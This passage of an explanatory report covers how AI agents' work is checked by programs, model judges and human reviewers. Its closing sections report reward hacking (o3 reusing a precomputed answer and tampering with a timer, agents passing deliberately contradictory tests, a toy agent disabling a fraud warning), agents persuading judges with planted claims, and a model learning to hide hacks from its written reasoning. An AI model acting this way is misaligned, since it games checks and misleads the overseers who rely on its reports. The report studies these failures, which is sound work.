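Rosset and colleagues also had an agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, try to design the verifier. They deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts and left it the code and general principles. The agent reached a κ of around 0.55 in about a day, whereas the human expert had taken three weeks to reach about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds or tightened wording after individual failures, while the expert had drawn general rules from many failures, such as separating nitpicks from critical mistakes. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it raised κ further. Part of that gain could be chance, because κ varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs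 with identical prompts.

### An earlier and less favorable result

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories that six experts labeled. None of the 12 model judges it tested had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own checking programs had a precision of 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of the successes, compared with 83.1% for the most precise judge. One program, whose expected answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park.

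The judges often accepted what the agent wrote. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and the judge agreed. Another agent put a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, but the judge reported a purchase. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it reported one.

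The 70% and the Universal Verifier's 8% measure different things, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. On the three largest benchmarks in the set, experts counted a little over a quarter of the trajectories as successes. At that success rate, the most precise judge would have accepted roughly one failure in eight, compared with the Universal Verifier's 8%. However, the judges in the two studies were tested on different agents, and the models in AgentRewardBench are now old.

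### Evidence that the recording lacks

A screenshot of an agent clicking "Save" doesn't show what the file contains. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a judge inspect the computer after the agent has stopped. The judge lists what must be true if the task succeeded and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. For unresolved items, a second model called the Probe operates the computer to find the missing evidence. It is told not to finish or repair the task. After at most two rounds of probing, the judge must decide.

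The judge needs to be told where to look. In one task, the agent had to switch off a feature of a presentation program, and no screenshot showed the setting. When the check named only the setting, the Probe searched for nine steps and found nothing. VeriCUA's check also named the menu, and the Probe needed only two steps.

Wang and colleagues trained a small judge on tasks that a program could also check. When the judge hadn't used the Probe, it received a larger reward for a correct verdict and a larger penalty for a wrong one. The table shows how often its verdicts matched the program's.

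| Tasks | GPT-5.4 as judge | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Phone | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| Web | 58.5% | 62.8% |

On desktop tasks, the only kind it trained on, VeriCUA did no better than GPT-5.4, though it needed far less probing. Without the Probe, its agreement on these tasks fell to 74.1%. The result for web tasks is poor, since a coin toss would agree half the time. A program supplied the right verdict for all of the tasks in the study, so the study doesn't show how well the judge would do on tasks without one.

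In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) instead attach proof to each verdict. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Sauron, one part of their system, searches the final files and the trajectory. It finds that the report puts Amazon purchases at $1,147, while the account data the agent retrieved add up to $1,832.48.

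Each such finding must cite its source. A program retrieves the source and compares exact values. If the finding needs interpretation, a separate model is given only the finding and the cited passage, and judges whether the passage supports the finding. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the confirmed findings support it, and keeps those findings as a receipt that a person can inspect. If Sauron can't decide whether a criterion is met, it marks the criterion as unmet.

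In 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 human-labeled criteria, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it flagged were unmet. The figures for Gandalf, the next best judge, were 94% and 90%. Sauron cost about $3 per task. A second test used 637 runs with planted faults and a clean version of each. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. The best of the other judges, which had the full trajectory, flagged 84% and 13%.

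Seeing the trajectory seems to matter more than checking the findings. Removing the trajectory lowered Sauron's combined accuracy score (F1) by 0.15, from 0.96. Removing the checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, though a company that has to justify its decisions may still want the evidence they provide. All the runs in both tests came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so the results may not carry over to other agents.

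### Research reports, security and medicine

How well a language model judges written work depends heavily on the field and the kind of criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people label whether research reports and coding trajectories met specific criteria. They scored model judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge labels correctly. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding trajectories, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%.

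These judges did about as well as people at applying a written criterion. But Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or depended on personal preference. The annotators also came from professional labeling teams, so the figures don't show whether a researcher in the field would trust the reports.

In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to computer break-ins, the judges' scores were close to an expert's. A security specialist graded 60 checkpoints in ten trajectories each without seeing the judges' scores. For 98% of the checkpoints, the scores differed by at most one point, and the judges were slightly stricter. Only one specialist took part, so we don't know how much a second specialist's scores would have differed.

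Medicine looks much harder to judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. They compared the judges' majority verdict with the physicians', using the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. A coin toss would score at most 0.5. The judges scored about 0.68 with the original rubric and 0.69 with the best of five alternatives. Physicians also disagree with each other about these conversations, which limits how well any judge can do. The judges used low reasoning settings, and more reasoning might help.

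### Known errors and what helps

Writing the rubric in advance stops a judge from inventing whole criteria, but not from reading too much into the ones it has. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps in coding tasks as compulsory. Other models counted a whole criterion as met on partial evidence. Telling judges to be strict didn't reliably help. It raised one weak model's score by 11.8 points and lowered a stronger model's by 9.2.

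Every model did worse at judging a coding trajectory when it was given four or five criteria together instead of one at a time, often by ten points or more. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model also helped, though it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Judges from different developers may catch some of those errors, because the three leading models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

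Judges can also favor the answer they read first, a longer answer, or text like their own. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the effect of order. One remedy for the last bias is to use a judge from another model family. But the same paper notes that judges may prefer such text because it is familiar, so a judge from another family may share the bias. In SecRespond, where the judges used a detailed rubric, they gave their own families no noticeable advantage.

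There is less evidence on how to prevent a preference for longer answers. A company could test for it with a metamorphic relation, by adding a page of accurate but irrelevant text to an answer. If no criterion concerns length or focus, the score shouldn't rise.

To keep a judge from believing the agent's claims, the system has to compare them with something the agent didn't write. Some of Sauron's planted faults made the agent's claims contradict the final state. Two other judges had the full trajectory but flagged the clean runs more often than the runs with these faults. Sauron's detection rate was 90 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

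Persuasion is a harder problem. An agent might try to sway the judge by writing in its report that "the finance team has already approved these figures", or by addressing the judge directly. A program that compares two numbers is immune to this. A model that sees only one finding and one passage is less exposed than one that reads the whole report, but the passage may contain the persuasive text. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text can still mislead Sauron, which they haven't tested against agents trained to exploit it.

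A judge may also be unable to see a mistake. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, all now old, solve problems with known answers and judge each other's solutions. Judges rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, much as Iyengar found for programming tests. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but on very easy and very hard problems a stronger judge was sometimes little better than a weaker one.

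### Criteria that ask for a fact

"The analysis is rigorous" is a poor criterion because it only restates the judgment that the company wanted help with. "The analysis compares all regions over the same years" is better because it can be checked as a fact, and anyone who disputes the verdict can point to the years. One test of a criterion is whether two people who disagree about it could settle the matter by looking at the same page.

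| Restates the judgment | Asks for a fact | What the fact leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The market report is thorough | It covers every lock brand at three named retailers | Brands that sell only elsewhere |
| The reply shows empathy | It names the customer's problem and apologizes for the delay | Whether the customer feels understood |
| The recommendation is sound | It says which findings would reverse it | Whether the company should enter the market |

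The factual criteria are easier to judge but narrower. An agent can apologize in every reply without helping anyone, so the company should still have people read some replies.

WorkForge, the system that builds office tasks from facts in real files, produces such criteria in bulk. According to *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, it checks the main claims of a hidden solution plan against the files before it writes the criteria. The judge can therefore compare a report with recorded facts instead of relying on its own knowledge.

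Dividing a vague criterion into smaller ones isn't enough to make it checkable by a program. Han and Kim worked with 75 smaller criteria for medical conversations, news summaries and chat. They used a model to look for criteria that any of four simple programs could check, and it found none.

Even a factual criterion can leave room for interpretation. Sauron's verdict differed from the human label on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these differences came from how the criterion was read rather than from the evidence. Usually Sauron applied the literal wording where the annotators were satisfied overall. A company can settle many such cases in advance by writing down which details matter.

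### What agreement with people proves

If a judge agrees with human annotators, the company can use it in their place on similar tasks. This doesn't show that either is right. Suppose a judge disagrees with the human labels in a share *d* of cases, and the labels themselves are wrong in a share *h*. For yes-or-no verdicts, the judge's true error rate lies between

|*d* − *h*| and *d* + *h*.

The Universal Verifier disagreed with the Browserbase labels in 12% of cases. If 10% of those labels were wrong, the verifier's error rate could range from 2%, if all the wrong labels were among the disagreements, to 22%, if none were.

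Some of the labels were probably wrong. Browserbase's annotators first judged each trajectory alone, then saw the verifier's reasoning and could revise their verdicts. They changed 34 outcome verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and the annotator passed it, but the results showed a cheaper car.

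That was a real correction, but plausible but mistaken reasoning could also change people's minds, so agreement is weaker evidence once annotators have read the judge's explanation. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The κ between verifier and annotators was 0.39 before the annotators saw its reasoning and 0.63 afterward, while two annotators who hadn't seen the reasoning agreed with each other at 0.57.

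Experts also make mistakes or apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled as successes, and counted eight as failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

Agreement among several judges proves even less. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria on which their five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed noticeably more with each other but no more with human experts. A company that measured only agreement between its judges would have thought the new criteria were better.

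Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because whoever plants an error knows the right verdict without asking anyone. A company could change one figure in a finished market report, swap a quotation for one that doesn't support its claim, and see whether the judge notices. This works for errors of fact, but people can plant a bad recommendation this way only if they already agree on what makes it bad.

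## What can human reviewers establish, and where should they look?

If neither a program nor a model judge can settle whether a result is acceptable, a person has to decide. When the question is subjective, that person's verdict can be final. For example, the head of marketing decides whether the slides for a product launch suit her. Barr and colleagues note that a human oracle could even count as sound and complete if correctness is a subjective human assessment. But she can be wrong, like anyone else, about whether the sales figure on the third slide matches the accounts. On matters of fact, a human verdict is only evidence, and its value depends on how many faults reviewers miss and which results they look at.

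### What a verdict costs

Software testers call the effort of judging results by hand the human oracle cost. One way they reduce it is to remove test steps that don't affect the outcome. Barr and colleagues also describe a system that generates readable test inputs instead of random strings, and people judged the results faster and more accurately. Someone checking an agent's refund could see only the order, the complaint and the payment instead of the whole trajectory. However, whoever shortens the record may also remove the evidence of a mistake.

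Companies can also use cheaper reviewers. Pastore and colleagues showed that crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could judge test results, but the researchers had trouble explaining the problems clearly, and the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct results from incorrect ones. Experienced workers are also available in large numbers. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) drew on more than 60,000 of their evaluations, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks.

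Review doesn't have to be cheap to be worthwhile. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to review an agent's attempt, and does the task herself if she rejects it. If she accepts a share *p* of attempts, she spends an average of

1 + 7(1 − *p*)

hours per task. This is less than seven whenever *p* is above one in seven. The calculation leaves out the cost of any faults she misses.

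### How professionals graded realistic work

These numbers are close to those in *GDPval*, a large OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with an expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model did each of these tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work.

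The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, so their ranking depends partly on how much graders care about layout. Graders may also have recognized some of the models, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict *H* the value 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the expert's, and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

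1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

It came to 70.8%, and two people choosing at random would reach at least 50%. What does this imply about one verdict? Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work really is better, and each grader independently recognizes it with probability *a*. Then

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.708,

so *a* is about 0.82, and a majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time. This is optimistic if graders tend to make the same mistakes. It is also meaningless for tasks where neither piece of work is really better.

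The models in that study are now old, and newer results are hard to compare with it. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of the tasks, on which Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest Elo score as of September. Elo scores rank models against each other and don't show how often a professional would prefer their work.

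### What 94% agreement can hide

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

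An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GDPval. The higher rate is little evidence of how well evaluators judge close cases, because even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two people who each accepted a random 2.9% of projects would also agree 94.4% of the time (0.029² + 0.971²). Many cases weren't close, since 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete.

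Evaluators also had a harder task, which was to compare two agents' work and say which was closer to acceptable, or that they were equally close. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In most disagreements, one evaluator preferred one agent's work and the other called a tie. They made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on whether work was acceptable to fall as agents improved.

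Agents have improved a great deal. People accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, though it doesn't name the graders. Two people who each accepted 40% of projects at random would agree only about half the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative than the old one. It would also be expensive. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* acknowledges that manual grading makes it hard to test new agents often.

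Partial success can still fall short of what an employer needs. Epoch AI judges agents on its own work, such as graphic design and research planning, by the standards it applies to its staff. The leading models scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

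### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because one of them missed a fact, because they apply different standards, or because the request was unclear. Each cause has a different remedy, so it is worth identifying the cause. The table uses the market report on Denmark as an example.

| Cause | Example | What happens when they compare notes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | One reviewer didn't notice that the sales figure is ten years old | She sees the date and changes her verdict | More time, or a second reviewer |
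| Different standards | Both see three clumsy sentences, and only one rejects the report | They agree on the facts and the request but not the verdict | A written standard, or one person who decides |
| Unclear request | One expects online sales to be covered, the other only shops | Each can defend a reading of the request | Ask whoever made the request |

Reviewers should write down their verdicts and reasons before they compare notes, and then show each other the evidence, such as a page that gives a date. If they share their conclusions first, the junior reviewer may defer to the senior one.

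Patterns across many reviews can also help explain why reviewers disagree. A reviewer who rejects similar work twice as often as everyone else probably has a stricter standard. If reviewers split on the same few tasks, the requests for those tasks are probably unclear. A reviewer who unknowingly receives the same report twice and gives different verdicts may have missed something the first time. Having reviewers judge work that was already accepted can show how strict they are, as METR's 68% baseline did for its maintainers.

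Benchmarks may understate the third problem. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. Reviewers have more to disagree about when the task is a two-line request that a manager wrote between meetings.

### How many results to review

Suppose a share *f* of an agent's results are faulty, and a reviewer notices a share *d* of the faults she comes across. If she reviews *n* results chosen at random, the chance that she finds at least one fault is

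1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*.

If 1% of results are faulty, a reviewer who notices every fault has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If she notices only 60% of faults, the chance falls to 45%, so more often than not she will report that the sample was clean.

By the same formula, it takes about 300 clean results to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. If 1% were faulty and reviewers missed nothing, a random sample of 300 would look clean only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If reviewers notice only 60% of faults, 300 clean results show only that the rate is below about 1.7%, and they would need about 500 to show that it is below 1%. A company that makes 20,000 refunds a month would still make nearly 200 faulty ones at a rate just below 1%.

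If the company has a second reviewer, giving each person a different 100 results is better for discovering that a problem exists than having both read the same 100. Suppose 1% of results have a fault and each reviewer independently notices 60% of the faults in what they read. If both read the same results, together they notice 84% of the faults in them and have a 57% chance of finding at least one. If they read different results, that chance is 70%.

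Some overlap between reviewers is still useful because it can show how much they miss. Say one reviewer finds 12 faults in a batch, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of what the first one found. If she also caught half of all the faults, there are about 20, of which the two have found 16. The real number is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too.

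### Where to look

Reviewers can find faults faster by checking results that a partial check has flagged than by sampling at random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are faulty, and a partial check flags 100 results that include 12 of the 20. A careful reviewer of the 100 flagged results finds 12 faults, while 100 results chosen at random contain two on average. Reviewers can also use disagreements between two agents and violated metamorphic relations to choose which results to check.

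Review effort should also depend on how much money an error could lose. If a review costs $10, catches 60% of faults, and 2% of payments are wrong, reviewing an $80 refund saves an average of $0.96, even if the whole amount would otherwise be lost. Reviewing a $9,000 payment saves $108. The company should review every payment of that size and only a sample of the small ones. Mazeika and colleagues similarly audited every project that evaluators had marked as a success, because successes were so rare that a few false ones would have distorted the results.

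But reviewing only flagged results would miss the other eight faults. And if a new version of the agent makes mistakes that the check can't detect, the number of flags may fall while the number of faults rises, and the company will think the agent has improved. Some review must therefore remain random, including among results that passed every check. If the company reviews all 100 flagged results and finds 12 faults, then reviews 100 of the other 900 at random and finds one, it can estimate the total as 12 + 9 × 1 = 21. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on that one fault, but the company couldn't estimate the total without the random review.

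Reviewers should start with the part of a result that the client will use, such as a 3D model or the formulas in a spreadsheet, because a picture or summary may not match it. For a bathroom redesign in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model was crude and malformed, but only someone who opened the file could see this.

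### Helping reviewers judge work they could not do

Reviewers sometimes look in the right place and still miss the fault because the work is too difficult for them. Researchers have tried three main ways to help: model-written critiques, debates between models, and dividing the work into parts.

A critique points to a possible fault, which is often easier to confirm than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticize computer code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The model also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting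 good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right, in the hope that each adviser will expose the other's errors. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people one short argument for each of two answers to questions about a long text, but this didn't help them choose. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated before judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help.

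These experiments had advantages that office work lacks. Each question had one right answer, and the debaters could quote from a text that contained it. If two models debate whether a company should expand into Canada, there may be no text that contains the answer, and it may be that neither side is wrong.

Dividing the work lets a person judge pieces she can understand. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarize sections of a book, then summarize those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire book. But the final summaries often read like lists of events, and a theme that runs through the whole book may not be visible in any one section. A lawyer who reviews a contract clause by clause can similarly miss a contradiction between two clauses that are each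 acceptable when read alone.

More recent studies suggest that the form of the help matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after hearing from one, though those skeptical of mainstream views gained less.

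A model's verdict would be especially unhelpful if the model overrates new agents. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to accept about as many projects by earlier agents as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company could use such a judge to decide which results to review first, but should probably hide its verdict from the reviewer.

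The center also has a second agent criticize each project and send it back for revision until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. This improves the work, but the remaining faults are ones that both agents missed, so they are likely to be harder for a human reviewer to find as well.

### Tired and trusting reviewers

Reviewers get worse as a session goes on. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The decline may be smaller for reviewers, because reading reports is more interesting than watching a pointer. A company can check by comparing how many faults its reviewers find early and late in a session.

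Rare faults are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A company that plants faults in half of a test set may conclude that its reviewers notice 93% of faults, when they would notice far fewer in everyday work. It should plant faults rarely and mix them into the normal workload.

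A good agent makes this problem worse, because faults become rarer and reviewers learn to expect good work. Advice from a machine can also lead experts to miss what they would otherwise have seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

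Reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Among patients examined without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so some other change may have caused the drop. Still, a company that relies on its staff to catch an agent's mistakes could have them do some of the work themselves and record their own verdict before seeing one from a machine.

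## What does training do to an agent when only part of success is checked?

A check can do more than accept or reject finished work. A developer can also use its verdicts to train the agent, and then a flaw in the check can change how the agent behaves on later tasks. One way to do this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an executable success criterion computes the training signal. A common version has four steps:

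1. The agent attempts the same task several times, say eight.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the agent learns nothing. For a task with pass rate *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is ½. Tian and colleagues note that developers therefore routinely discard tasks that the agent always or never passes.

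Because the reward doesn't show why an attempt passed, step 4 reinforces whatever the agent did in that attempt, including any shortcut the program failed to detect.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this verifier's law and predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He listed five conditions, which the table applies to two tasks from earlier sections.

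| Condition | Repairing a bug that tests cover | The market report on Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly, though maintainers also care about style | Directors may disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Often | A review takes hours |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with many reviewers |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Tests miss some errors | Reviewers miss some too |
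| The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them | By the share of tests passed | Roughly |

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because benchmark builders choose tasks they can check, so most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if ease of verification had no effect on training.

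The law is also hard to refute, since a defender can say that any unsolved task isn't possible yet. But it fails if "easy to verify" means only that a check is quick and accurate. A computer can instantly check a guess at a random 30-character password, yet training won't help an agent guess it, because every wrong guess gets the same score of zero. The fifth condition excludes this case. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks don't meet that condition on individual problems, and suggests averaging the pass-or-fail results over many problems. Averaging helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds.

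Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with his view, although a proof checker gives no credit for a nearly complete proof.

### Does the skill carry over?

Progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models are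 included. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but considers that judgment very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of this evidence involves tasks with clear answers. There is no comparable estimate for other tasks, so the figure can't show whether progress on them is slower.

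In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their open-ended tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI research papers that frontier agents wrote. These results support the claim that there is a gap, as does Redwood Research's estimate that time horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60. Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring it at two or more points in time.

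Agents have also improved quickly at some tasks that people grade, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But this doesn't show that skill carried over from tasks that can be checked mechanically, because developers may have trained their models on similar projects, using rubrics to grade them.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those with better mathematics scores had improved little in other fields. They then trained one model in two ways, using only mathematics. Reinforcement learning on right answers also improved the model in other fields, whereas imitating written solutions often made it worse there. The tests in those fields also had answers that a program could check, so the study provides little evidence about strategy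 memos or legal advice.

### A reward that covers only the tests

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in a company's refund software, and its reward depends only on whether the tests pass. It can write a careful fix, write a tangle of special cases that nobody can read, or switch off the fraud warning that keeps causing trouble. No test covers readability or the fraud warning.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developer keeps only the attempts that pass in each round and trains the agent to imitate them. If the agent uses method *i* in a share *sᵢ* of attempts and passes with probability *aᵢ*, its share in the next round is

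*sᵢ*′ = *sᵢaᵢ* / Σ *sⱼaⱼ*.

| Method | Chance of passing | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fix | 70% | 60% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Tangled fix | 80% | 30% | 29.5% | 8.7% |
| Fraud warning off | 95% | 10% | 54.9% | 90.1% |
| **All attempts that pass** | | 75.5% | 86.7% | 93.4% |

The developer sees the pass rate rise from 75.5% to 93.4%, while careful fixes almost disappear.

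If the developer then adds a check that catches one in five attempts that switch off the warning, switching it off passes 76% of the time, less often than the tangled fix. Training therefore moves the agent to another unchecked flaw, and after 20 rounds about 80% of the attempts are tangled.

Real training also makes careful work more successful. If careful fixes eventually passed the check 96% of the time, training would favor them, even though nobody had rewarded readability. An unchecked quality is at risk mainly when sacrificing it makes the agent more likely to pass.

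### How often agents exploit their checks

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the intended task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found it in 39 of 128 runs (30%) by OpenAI's o3 on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. METR suggests the rate may be higher on the research tasks because agents could see the whole scoring program. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead it returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timer.

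It can be hard to tell a hack from a strange but honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict their written descriptions, so that any pass must be a hack. The agents had instructions to follow the description if the two conflicted. On one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time.

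Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also made agents less successful on ordinary tasks. Letting the agent stop and report the conflict lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on a second set of altered tasks. Agents may therefore cheat more when they have no acceptable way to fail.

These rates come from tasks that invite cheating, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Hidden tests may also be less useful if agents anticipate them. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model working on an impossible coding task considered what hidden tests might check after submission.

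### Penalizing what an agent writes about its shortcuts

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some write that they intend to cheat. If a developer penalizes such statements, an agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the model's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

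If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have decreased only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than 61%. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was disappearing.

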